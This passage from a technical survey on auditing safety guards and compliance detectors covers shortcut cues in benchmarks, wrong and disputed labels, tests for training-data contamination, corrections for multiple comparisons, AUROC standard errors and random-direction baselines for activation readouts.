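Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, used this approach on a biology task. They had trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether an immune receptor binds to a protein fragment from the outputs of five analysis tools. The model reached an AUROC of 0.814 with these outputs, while a version without them stayed at chance. The model seemed to have learned to use the biological evidence.

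In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained simple text classifiers on the tool outputs. With all five outputs joined, the classifiers had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.49, so an auditor who stopped there would have found nothing. On the output of one tool alone, a classifier that counted short strings of characters reached 0.637. The useful strings came from database identifiers in a file name, which happened to differ between binding and non-binding examples. As Liu and colleagues added the other outputs back one at a time, the score fell steadily to 0.488 because the irrelevant text made the identifiers harder to detect. A classifier that counted whole words missed the identifiers even in the output that contained them, and scored 0.495.

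In the second stage they blanked out the identifiers everywhere in the input and reran the trained model unchanged. Its AUROC fell to 0.497. Blanking out the protein fragments instead, as a control, left the AUROC at 0.815, so the model had depended almost entirely on the identifiers.

An auditor can use the same procedure on a guard, screening the rule, the user's message, the conversation history and any tool outputs separately, with both words and short character strings. An off-the-shelf guard is less likely than Liu and colleagues' model to depend on a quirk of the test data. They trained their model on examples with the same kind of identifiers, whereas the guard can have learned a benchmark's quirks only if its makers trained it on similar data.

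Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for cues. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two older and much smaller language models, on tasks that included judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their procedure works as follows:

1. A language model looks at unlabelled examples and proposes cues, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. The programs run on 5,000 labelled examples. A cue survives if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a part held back for checking.
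3. For each surviving cue, the procedure checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the cue is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites examples to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. The cue's own program confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the label.
5. The classifier runs on the original and the rewritten texts. If its probability for the associated label falls clearly enough, it depends on the cue.

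On the sentence task, 625 proposals were narrowed to 172 distinct cues and then to the ten strongest. All ten passed the check in step 3 for both classifiers, but the edits confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Here too, the classifiers didn't depend on every cue that correlated with their mistakes.

The screening accounts for most of the saving. Writing and checking the edits for ten cues cost $7.12 of the $9.54 total. At the same price per cue, editing examples for all 172 would have cost about $122. Auditors can also reuse the edited texts for every detector, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for both classifiers, so each additional detector adds only the cost of running it.

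Screening misses cues that a short program can't express, such as a topic or a writing style. It can also fail to confirm a rare cue because there are too few examples. The cue most strongly associated with a label on the sentence task wasn't confirmed for either classifier, but it had only 27 usable edits, and the average change was about as large as for some confirmed cues. That result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that the classifiers ignore the cue.

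### Checking that an edit preserves the correct label

All these tests assume that the auditor knows the correct verdict after an edit. A program computes that verdict in the crossed benchmark. But when a language model rewrites free text, the new wording can change the correct verdict, so a detector that changes its verdict may be right.

Ravuru and Srivastava asked a human reviewer to check 100 edits that their second language model had accepted. The edits had removed the intended cue in 98 cases and preserved the correct label in 94. They preserved the label 98% of the time for a task of recognising toxic comments but 90% for the sentence task, where a small change such as "never" to "rarely" can matter. The reviewer counted five borderline cases as failures, and accepting them would raise the 90% to 100%.

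The checking model is less reliable on difficult cases. On 1,350 sentence pairs chosen because people often disagreed about them, it matched the majority of human annotators on 80.3%. It also accepted about 16% of the wrong labels it checked. An auditor whose cases are mostly borderline therefore can't assume that 94% of the edits will be sound.

Errors in the edits limit how small an effect an auditor can detect. If 6% of edits change the correct verdict, a perfect detector will change its verdict in 6% of cases. TS-Guard changed its verdict on 3 of 64 records (4.7%), so a 6% error rate in the edits could account for all three changes. Such errors could not account for Latent Policy Guard's failure to change its verdicts, because the labels in that test came from a calculation.

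A sample of 100 also leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. With 94 of 100 edits sound, the true share of faulty ones could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Checking 500 edits instead would narrow that range to roughly 4% to 8%. This would cost $50 at the invented price of ten cents a label used earlier, and the auditor pays it once, however many detectors run on the edited texts.

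## Benchmarks that cannot tell a good detector from a bad one

A faulty benchmark misleads the auditor about every detector tested on it, whereas a faulty edit spoils only one test case. Adding more benchmarks with the same fault repeats the error. Word counts may predict the labels, so a detector can score well without applying the rule. The labels may also be wrong. Finally, a detector's developers may have trained it on the test items, in which case even a sound benchmark doesn't show how that detector handles new text.

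### Labels that word counts can predict

The usual check for the first problem is a bag-of-words classifier that never receives the rule. The auditor splits the benchmark into five parts, keeping versions of the same case together. The classifier counts the words in each text, gives less weight to words that appear in most texts, and learns from four parts which words go with which label. It then scores the fifth part. The auditor repeats this until every text has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it.

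The resulting AUROC is the benchmark's *floor*. A detector that scores below the floor has not shown that it can do anything word counts can't. The check takes minutes on a laptop and needs no model passes or new labels.

Sadhu and colleagues ran it on seven public compliance benchmarks. They call a benchmark *degenerate* if its floor is high and their readout doesn't clearly exceed it. The bag of words and the readout in the table both had labelled cases from each benchmark. The last column gives the best of four guards (Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and the HarmBench classifier), which had no labelled cases.

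| Benchmark | Verdict | Bag of words | Readout | Best guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | Degenerate | 0.982 | 0.784 | 0.574 |
| AIReg-Bench | Degenerate | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.603 |
| SafePyramid | Degenerate | 0.90 or more | 0.871 | 0.522 |
| OmniCompliance | Degenerate | 0.896 | 0.952 | 0.908 |
| CompliBench | Borderline | 0.879 | 0.700 | 0.522 |
| FlexBench | Clean | 0.802 | 0.832 | 0.849 |
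| IFEval | Clean | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.560 |

The count of four in seven depends on the cut-off for a "high" floor. The count excludes CompliBench, which has a floor of 0.879, although the readout scores far below that floor. A cut-off of 0.85 would raise the count to five.

These benchmarks inflate some detectors' scores more than others. On DynaBench, the bag of words reached 0.982 only when it trained on part of the test set. When Sadhu and colleagues trained it on DynaBench's separate training data, its F1 on the test set was between 0.51 and 0.61, below the score of about 0.66 from flagging every conversation. The words that give away the label are therefore specific to the test set, and a guard that has never seen labelled cases from it can't exploit them.

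Averaged over all seven benchmarks, the calibrated readout leads the best guard by 0.17, but on the two clean ones it leads by only 0.03. An auditor who ranked detectors by the overall average would rely mostly on benchmarks that can't support the ranking. Even the small lead on the clean benchmarks is doubtful, because IFEval consists of prompts with formatting instructions, and the readout failed to beat a simple count of formatting features in any of IFEval's seven categories.

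The shortcut can be in any part of the input. In SafePyramid, which pairs conversations with rules, the conversation alone predicts the label no better than chance (0.500). The rule alone reaches 0.90 or more, because some rules go with violations much more often than others. CompliBench records the guideline in force at each turn, and that record predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.990. Of the 830 turns that break a guideline, 823 have a guideline that the benchmark's makers altered to induce the violation. The auditor therefore has to check each part separately, as in the search for cues described earlier.

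Expert labels don't remove the problem either. Human experts labelled AIReg-Bench's 120 documents, yet word counts still reach 0.957. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in style between compliant and non-compliant documents, which exists whoever labels them.

### Why deleting the outcome barely helped

Each OmniCompliance case originally had a field describing what the regulator did, such as imposing a fine of 725,000 euros for privacy violations. Deleting this field was an obvious repair to try, and Sadhu and colleagues did so before running their main tests, but the readout's AUROC fell only from 0.968 to 0.952 after refitting.

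The rest of the case contains much the same information. The cases come from enforcement records, so their outcomes were settled before anyone wrote the scenarios. A writer who knows that a company lost will probably describe its conduct unfavourably throughout.

Another baseline supports this explanation. Sadhu and colleagues ranked the compliance cases using a direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews. Although the direction was not trained on regulation, its average AUROC was 0.914, slightly above Qwen3Guard's 0.908.

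Before running their experiments, Sadhu and colleagues decided that their readout would pass only if it beat the strongest trivial baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least 12 of the 20 domains. It did so in 11. The strongest baseline in 14 domains was the sentiment direction, which an earlier calculation had accidentally left out. That omission was one reason the readout had appeared to pass in 13 domains. The floor depends on which baselines are tried, so an auditor who tries only word counts may set it too low.

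Benchmarks of harmful content have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Across seven common safety benchmarks, the bag of words had AUROCs between 0.766 and 0.903, and Sadhu and colleagues classed ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as degenerate. They also compared verdicts at fixed thresholds, using F1 averaged over the safe and unsafe classes:

| Detector | Average F1 on seven safety benchmarks (out of 100) |
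|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 84.4 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 79.3 |
| Bag of words | 74.6 |
| LLM judge (8 billion) | 71.0 |
| HarmBench classifier (7 billion) | 62.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 34.9 |

The comparison isn't fair, because the bag-of-words classifier was trained on labelled examples from each benchmark, while the guards ran at their shipped thresholds. It still shows that an F1 in the low seventies on these benchmarks is poor evidence that a detector understands harm.

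### Removing the pairs that cause the problem

Benchmarks for fact-checking judges have similar flaws. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) looked for them with a classifier even simpler than a bag of words. It classifies an answer without the question, using only six features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with one, the rate of hedging words, the word count, the average word length and the share of distinct words.

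TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark about common misconceptions, has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The six numbers separate true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715. Most of this separation comes from negation, and some of it is legitimate, because the correct reply to a misconception is often "no".

The result is much worse for HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones. The classifier scores 0.973 there from the six numbers. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a judge that marked long answers as invented would score very well. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA, and the classifier scores 0.971 on those. Confirming a result from one benchmark on the other therefore adds little independent evidence, because most of HaluBench has the same flaw.

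Namjoo and colleagues also built a repair, called Audit-Prune, that removes the worst question pairs without rewriting anything:

1. Fit the six-number classifier and give every pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the overall difference between true and false answers.
2. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and score the remaining pairs again.
3. Stop when the AUROC reaches a chosen limit, such as 0.53.
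4. Try putting each removed pair back, and keep it if the AUROC stays within the limit.

A pair's score is

**b = sum of |w| × |g| over the features whose gap matches the overall trend**

where

- g is the gap between the true and the false answer on one feature, in standard deviations
- w is the classifier's weight for that feature

Suppose true answers tend to contain more negations and more words than false ones, and these two features have weights of 0.7 and 0.2. In one pair, the true answer is two standard deviations higher than the false one on negations and one lower on word count. The pair's score is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The difference in length adds nothing to the score because it goes against the trend, which helps balance the benchmark.

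On TruthfulQA, the procedure kept 476 pairs and lowered the AUROC to 0.528. It needs no new labels, but it discards 40% of the questions, which makes confidence intervals nearly 30% wider. It also discards sound questions whose true answers happen to contain a negation.

The repair removes only the clues measured by the six numbers. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the answers alone, reached 83% accuracy on a revised TruthfulQA. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge of the facts rather than clues in the wording, but an auditor should still test the pruned set with a bag-of-words classifier before trusting it.

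Pruning suits benchmarks where only a minority of cases contain the clue. If the clue appears throughout the collection, as the tone of enforcement records seems to, the auditor needs cases built differently, such as the crossed rules and scenarios described earlier.

### Wrong labels and disputed ones

Even when an example's wording doesn't predict its label, wrong labels can lower the better detector's score. Two recent papers introducing new guards argue that many of their guards' apparent errors are errors in the benchmarks.

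In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) built a judge out of several language-model agents. The judge retrieves passages from a written policy, then one agent argues that a reply violates them, another argues that it doesn't, and a third decides. The researchers examined cases where the judge disagreed with a benchmark's labels and found several labels that looked wrong. For example, the benchmark labels as safe a chatbot reply that recommends cinnamon and raw egg as a treatment for diabetes, and another that agrees to write a fake news article meant to cause panic.

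*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a guard model that screens user requests. The smaller version of the guard missed an average of 9.5% of the requests labeled harmful across seven benchmarks. Its developers reviewed the failures and concluded that most of these apparent misses were harmless requests mislabeled as harmful. If half of them were, the true miss rate would be about 5%.

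The two reviews change labels in opposite directions, from "safe" to "unsafe" in CourtGuard's published examples and from "unsafe" to "safe" among HaloGuard's misses. Each correction favours the guard whose verdicts prompted the review. This could happen even if every correction were right, because both reviews started from disagreements between the labels and the developers' own guard, and such a review can't find wrong labels that the guard agrees with.

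An invented example shows the size of the effect. A benchmark has 1,000 cases, 100 of them mislabeled. Guards A and B each judge 90% of the cases correctly, and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the label errors. Reviewers who make no mistakes check every case where A disagrees with the label.

| Reference labels | Guard A's accuracy | Guard B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 82.0% | 82.0% |
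| After reviewing only A's disagreements | 91.0% | 89.2% |
| All labels correct | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The review finds 90 of the 100 wrong labels. Guard A made the same mistakes as the other ten labels, so its answers there still count as correct. Guard B was right about nine of those ten but is marked wrong on all nine. The two guards are equally good, but their scores now differ by 1.8 percentage points, which is more than the gap between many leading guards. In the CourtGuard paper, for example, the best version of CourtGuard has an average accuracy of 0.87 and WildGuard has 0.86.

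Reviewers who see a guard's reasoning may also be inclined to accept it. Suleymanov and colleagues asked a legal expert to assess CourtGuard's verdicts and explanations on 33 privacy and copyright cases, and the expert agreed with 93.9% of them. An expert who judged the cases before seeing the explanations might have agreed less often.

Some of these labels are better called disputed than wrong. Suleymanov and colleagues object to the diabetes label because a policy from the industry group MLCommons forbids presenting false information as fact. A benchmark whose policy covers only deliberate abuse could label the same reply safe without contradicting that policy.

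The choice of labelling policy can change which guard scores higher. Across eight test sets with various labelling policies, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 0.82 accuracy and WildGuard 0.86. On another set, which three annotators labelled under the MLCommons policy, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.919 and WildGuard 0.885. Suleymanov and colleagues expected gpt-oss-safeguard to do well there because its prompt follows the same policy. The sets also contain different kinds of attack, so the policy may not explain the whole change.

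One of those eight sets consists of 50 replies to successful attacks. All of them are harmful, so a detector that flags everything would score 100%. The set counts as much towards the average as one with 450 mixed cases.

An auditor can avoid favouring one guard by having reviewers check a random sample of all cases without seeing the original label or any detector's verdict. If 30 of 300 sampled labels are wrong, the error rate across all cases is probably between about 7% and 14%. Reviewers can then check the cases where any of the compared detectors disagrees with the label, and use a method like the gradient check for wrong training labels to find more cases to check.

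### Items the detector has already seen

A detector can score well on a benchmark because it trained on the answers. The simplest way to check for this is to look at its published training data. The HaloGuard report lists 49,550 training records drawn from WildGuard's data, 30,006 from Aegis 2.0, 5,082 from ToxicChat and 2,576 from Aegis 1.0. Its developers tested the guard on seven benchmarks, which include test sets from the same four collections.

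Four of the seven results describe performance on familiar kinds of text, because a test set usually has the same style and labelling policy as training data from the same collection. This overlap doesn't mean that test items leaked into training, and for three of the four sources the list specifies the training portion. The other three benchmarks (OpenAI Moderation, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench) don't appear in the list and are better evidence of how the guard handles new data.

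Many developers publish no such list, but several statistical tests are meant to detect exposure from the model's behaviour. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) compared three such tests that require output probabilities.

*LLM Dataset Inference* uses the fact that text from a model's training data is usually slightly more predictable to the model than similar new text. The auditor needs the suspect texts and a comparison set of the same kind that the model certainly did not train on. For every text, the auditor computes several measures of predictability, such as the average probability of its tokens. The auditor then trains a simple classifier on half of the data to combine these measures into a score, and uses the other half to test statistically whether the suspect texts score as more familiar than the comparison texts.

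*Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* makes its own comparison set:

1. Cut the suspect documents into snippets and train a small language model on half of them.
2. Split each remaining snippet into a beginning and an ending, and have the small model write a new ending.
3. Train one classifier to tell real endings from artificial ones using the text alone, and a second using the text and the audited model's predictability measures.
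4. Test whether the second classifier does better. If it does, the audited model finds the real endings more familiar than their wording can explain.

*CoDeC* (Contamination Detection via Context) needs no comparison set. The auditor measures the probability the model assigns to a benchmark item by itself, and then again after another example from the benchmark. The example normally raises the probability of unfamiliar material, because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model has memorised the benchmark, the example adds little or lowers the probability. The contamination score is the share of items that become less probable. A score above 0.8 counts as contaminated, below 0.6 as clean, and anything between as inconclusive.

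Zarzecki and colleagues tried these tests on 25 language models. The tests were right in 201 (60%) of the 335 results for which the researchers knew the right answer. Always answering "not trained on" would sometimes have done better. In one experiment, three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had each trained on one of six benchmark portions, so that answer would be right in 15 of 18 cases. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 12, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 13 and CoDeC in 9.

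Each method fails for its own reason:

- LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases when it had a well-matched comparison set. With OLMo 2 it wrongly reported training on two benchmarks, probably because their training and test portions differ in difficulty or style. It also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues used 250 texts per side to fit the classifier and at least 1,000 for the test, and DynaBench's test set has only 543 conversations.
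- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference can't train a good enough writer on a benchmark's worth of text. With 2,000 documents, the artificial endings were so poor that the text-only classifier often had an AUROC near 0.9, which left little for the second classifier to add. With endings from a writer trained on far more text, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.
- CoDeC gives similar scores to the training and test portions of the same dataset. It can show that a model knows this kind of material, but not whether it trained on the test items.

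### Tests that need only the model's text

A newer method drops the need for probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, ask a model for the next token at chosen points in a document, once with related documents in front of it and once without. They count the points where the context turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and those where it does the reverse. The score is

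**S = harmful changes / (harmful changes + helpful changes)**

In one document that a small model had trained on, context helped at 2 points and hurt at 11, so S is 11/13, or 0.85. In a similar new document, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so S is 1/11, or 0.09.

Only about a tenth of the points change at all, so testing points at random wastes most of the calls. Lau and colleagues concentrate on words that appear in the same order in both the document and the context, which takes about a third as many calls. An audit of 100 documents with 16 points each takes at most 3,200 calls.

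On eleven open models, the scores separated datasets used in training from newer ones with an AUROC of 0.952, almost as well as CoDeC did with probabilities (0.961). This is consistent with CoDeC's poor results above because this task is easier. Lau and colleagues compared training data with text that appeared after training ended, whereas an auditor usually needs to distinguish a benchmark's test items from very similar training items. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that newer text may also differ in topic or style.

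The method didn't work well on commercial models. Without context, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 answered as an assistant in 93% of replies instead of continuing the document. Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models continued it, but their scores on likely training data were close to their scores on recent text.

When a model recites test items, that is direct evidence of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models by giving each a few solved examples and one test question, then letting it keep writing after its answer. The paper counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out that item's question, any options or context, and its reference answer in full. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from Baidu, recited 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9% of the HumanEval problems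 and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

They then marked every leaked item as wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The model in first place drops to last under the adjusted score. This probably penalises it too much, since a model may be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. But exact recitation is hard to explain without exposure, whereas a high familiarity score has other possible causes. The absence of recitation doesn't rule out exposure, because a model may have memorised items that it never writes out.

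### What this means for guards

All these results come from general language models and a few specialised in medicine or Polish, and none of the benchmarks in the recitation experiment concerned safety. The tests may work worse on guards, because they measure how familiar a text is to a model, not whether the model learned the verdict. Fine-tuning a guard only to predict "safe" or "unsafe" may barely make the text itself more predictable to it. The method of Lau and colleagues also requires a model to continue a document, which a guard that returns only a verdict can't do.

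Leaked benchmarks in base models still matter because developers build guards by fine-tuning those models. A developer may keep test items out of the fine-tuning data and still start from a model trained on them. An auditor can try the recitation test on an open guard's base model by giving it a few labelled items from a safety benchmark and checking whether it writes out others.

Fresh cases are more informative about the guard itself than any of these tests. The auditor writes new cases in the style of the benchmark and compares the guard's accuracy on old and new. *Benchleaking* reports a similar comparison for coding agents, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of 89 familiar tasks but 62.5% of modified versions. A drop like this could also mean that the new cases are harder, so the auditor should run several guards on both sets and look for one whose accuracy drops much more than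 the others'.

### Cheapest checks first

The table orders the checks by cost for a benchmark of 3,000 items. It uses the earlier figures of 32 milliseconds per pass, $2.35 per GPU-hour and an invented ten cents per human label.

| Check | What it needs | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Score a detector that flags everything and one that flags nothing | The labels | None |
| Fit a bag of words to each part of the input | A laptop | A few minutes |
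| Compare the guard's published training data with the benchmark's sources | Documents | An hour or two of reading |
| Rank the cases with a sentiment direction | 3,000 passes through an open model | 6 cents |
| Run CoDeC on the guard or its base model | 6,000 passes and output probabilities | 13 cents |
| Have three reviewers check 300 random labels | 900 labels | $90 |
| Write and label new cases | People who know the rule | More than any of the above |

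The order of the checks matters because an early failure can make the later ones unnecessary. If a word-count baseline scores 0.98, correcting the labels won't make the benchmark useful for comparing calibrated detectors, so the auditor can drop or prune it before paying any reviewers. If this floor is moderate, the benchmark is still usable as long as the auditor reports each detector's margin over the floor next to its score.

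The exposure checks can't rule out that a guard trained on the benchmark. A high CoDeC score or an overlap in the training data is a reason to spend money on new cases, but a low score is weak evidence against exposure. If a guard's training data is unpublished, the auditor should budget for new cases from the start.

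## False findings when many detectors meet many benchmarks

Even on sound benchmarks, an audit that makes many comparisons will find some differences that are due only to luck. *Why Prompt Optimization Works* gives the rule that the number of significant results expected by chance is the number of tests times the significance threshold. Suppose an auditor compares 10 detectors with a word-count baseline on 20 benchmarks and calls a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the detector and baseline were equally good.) If no detector differed from the baseline, about 10 of the 200 comparisons would still be significant.

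False findings remain a problem even when some of the differences are real. If 20 of the 200 comparisons involve a true difference and the test detects 80% of those, the auditor gets 16 true findings and 9 false ones, so more than a third of the findings are false.

Cheap testing makes this worse because cost does little to limit the number of comparisons. Running four guards and a judge on thirteen benchmarks costs about $6 by the earlier estimate. Five detectors form ten pairs, so thirteen benchmarks give 130 comparisons, with six or seven false findings expected if all five are equally good. According to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), comparing just four models in pairs gives a 26% chance of at least one false finding if the six tests are independent, and about 19% in a simulation.

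### Correcting for the number of tests

Some corrections limit the chance of even one false finding. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as the expected share of false findings among all the findings reported. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts each one with a formula that *Incoherent Values?* (2026) sets out:

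**q(i) = the smallest value of p(j) × M / j, over all j from i to M**

where

- M is the number of tests
- p(j) is the p-value at rank j
- q(i) is the adjusted p-value at rank i

Here are six invented p-values from comparing one guard with a baseline on six benchmarks:

| Rank | p-value | p × 6 / rank | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
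| 3 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.062 | 0.054 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.123 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

Five results have p-values below 0.05 before correction, three after Benjamini–Hochberg and one after Holm. The fourth result has the same Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value as the fifth, 0.054, because a smaller p-value can't have a larger adjusted value.

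The choice of correction method can decide whether any result counts as significant. *ProactBench* (2026) correlated one of its measures with six existing benchmarks. Three of the correlations were significant before correction and remained so after Benjamini–Hochberg, but none did after Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening whose findings the auditor will test again. Holm is safer when an operator will choose a guard based on a single result.

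Both methods need the number of comparisons the auditor made, including those left out of the write-up. *evalci* (2026) ranked nine language models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions and corrected for all 36 pairs, although it highlighted only the eight pairs adjacent in the ranking. The difference was not significant for three of those eight pairs.

When detectors are tested on the same items, chance also tends to push their scores in the same direction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) points to corrections that take advantage of this, such as the Westfall–Young method. This method reshuffles the results many times and each time records the strongest difference that chance produces across all the comparisons. It takes some computation but no further model runs.

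### How far a single AUROC can be off

Small test sets add another source of error. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUROC, meaning its typical distance from the value an unlimited supply of similar cases would give:

**SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀)}**

where

- A is the AUROC
- n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of violating and compliant cases
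- Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random violations both score as riskier than one random compliant case
- Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one random violation scores as riskier than two random compliant cases

The smallest test set in OmniCompliance, on discrimination in education, has 16 cases per class. Sadhu and colleagues' readout had an AUROC of 0.875 on it, so Q₁ is 0.778, Q₂ is 0.817 and A² is 0.766. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.109, 0.182 and 0.766, which add up to 1.057. Dividing by 16 × 16 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.064.

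| Cases per class | Standard error at AUROC 0.875 | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.064 | 0.75–1.00 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.83–0.92 |
| 1,500 | 0.006 | 0.86–0.89 |

A bag-of-words model scored 0.887 on the same 16 pairs. Its lead of 0.012 is less than a fifth of one standard error, so it is not evidence that word counts work better there.

Testing two detectors on the same cases measures the difference between them more precisely than testing them on separate cases, because their errors are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is again 0.064, and a gap must be at least about 0.13 to be significant. Even at a correlation of 0.8, the gap must be at least about 0.08.

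Auditors rarely know this correlation, so they usually estimate the uncertainty with a *paired bootstrap*. They draw a new test set of the same size from the existing pairs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the detectors. They do this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the range.

### Why 0.5 is the wrong baseline after a search

An AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing gives, but only if nobody chose the best of several attempts. To measure how much the choice of layer raises the scores of random directions, Sadhu and colleagues built a *selection null*:

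1. Draw 200 random directions.
2. Put each one through the same search as the readout, keeping the layer where it scores best on the held-out slice.
3. Score it at that layer on the test cases.
4. Compare the readout's AUROC with these 200 scores.

The random directions averaged 0.714. The readout's 0.952 is therefore 0.238 above what the search gives for free, compared with 0.452 above guessing.

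The advantage survives on fresh test cases, probably because compliant and violating texts differ along a few dominant patterns in the activations, and almost any direction lines up with these patterns a little. Depending on which way it lines up, a direction ranks most cases correctly or most of them backwards. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found an extreme case, in which 95% of random directions at one layer had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91. Such scores average about 0.5, but a search discards the backwards ones.

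By a rough calculation, this is enough to explain the 0.714. The 1-billion-parameter model has 17 layers to choose from, counting its input layer. If random directions had a mean AUROC of 0.5 at each layer with a standard deviation of 0.12, and the layers were independent, the best of 17 would average about 0.71 and the best of five would average 0.64.

Choosing the layer by its score on the test cases is a separate mistake that adds ordinary overfitting. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the final output turned out to be worse.

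The null depends on the search and the data. With a larger search, Sadhu and colleagues' random directions averaged 0.775. On two other tasks, recognising true statements and judging sentiment, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.65. An auditor therefore has to measure the null for each search, which is easy because the stored activations can be reused without running the model again.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) reports similar figures for chance in a test of whether the activations of Polish language models distinguish famous names from invented ones. Brzezinka shuffled the labels many times and repeated the search for the best layer after each shuffle. The 95th percentile of the shuffled scores was between 0.70 and 0.74, well below the 0.95 or more that the measures reached with the real labels. That percentile marks the upper end of what chance produces, whereas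 0.714 is an average, so a readout that scores 0.72 on OmniCompliance would be unremarkable.

Some results that look better than chance are no better than those from random directions. Sadhu and colleagues calibrated their readout on ten datasets and tested it on the law part of TRIDENT, where it had an AUROC of 0.549, compared with 0.555 for random directions. They also tried to fix rule blindness by building a direction from examples in which the rule varied. Its AUROC on OmniCompliance was 0.605, which would look like a weak success compared with 0.5, but random directions did better in 19 of the 20 domains.

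The number of random directions also limits how strong a finding can be. If none of the 200 matches the readout, the smallest p-value the auditor can report is 1/201, or about 0.005. With 20 domains, a single significant result would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less under either correction, which takes at least 399 random directions.

Researchers also make choices that don't look like a search, such as how to word a prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied readouts meant to show whether a model recognises that someone is testing it, which use the same difference of averages as the compliance readout. He built a direction from each of 36 combinations of prompts in four sizes of one model. The score rose with model size for 21 combinations and fell for 15. A researcher who tried only one wording could have reported either trend in good faith. The compliance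 readout is less sensitive to wording, with an AUROC of about 0.947 across several phrasings of the instruction, but an auditor should still report every phrasing they tried.

### A test fixed in advance

Margins over a null can't show which of two methods is better when one searches over more options than the other. A bag of words has no layer to choose, so its null is 0.5. Its score of 0.896 on OmniCompliance gives a margin of 0.396, larger than the readout's 0.238, even though the readout ranks those cases better. Comparing the methods directly avoids this problem. In the direct test described earlier, the readout had to beat the strongest trivial baseline in 12 of 20 domains and did so in 11.

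Sadhu and colleagues chose seven baselines before running any experiment, including word counts, text length and the sentiment direction from film reviews. A domain passed only if the paired-bootstrap interval for the readout's lead over the best baseline excluded zero after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The best baseline in each domain averaged 0.925, which was 0.027 below the readout.

The earlier count of 13 left out the sentiment direction because the code selected baselines by the beginning of their names and dropped this one without warning. The count also depended on a rounding error. One domain's adjusted p-value was 0.03 × 20 / 12, which is exactly 0.05 and so not below the limit. The software got 0.0499… because computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, and it counted the result as a pass.

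The second correction is debatable. Benjamini and Hochberg's original rule accepts a value equal to the limit, and under that rule the readout would probably have reached its 12 domains. The p-value is also much less certain than its rounding suggests, because an estimate of 0.03 from 2,000 bootstrap draws has a standard error of about 0.004. A different random seed could have put the domain on either side of the limit. Whether the count is 11 or 12, the readout's average lead over baselines that cannot interpret the rules is small.

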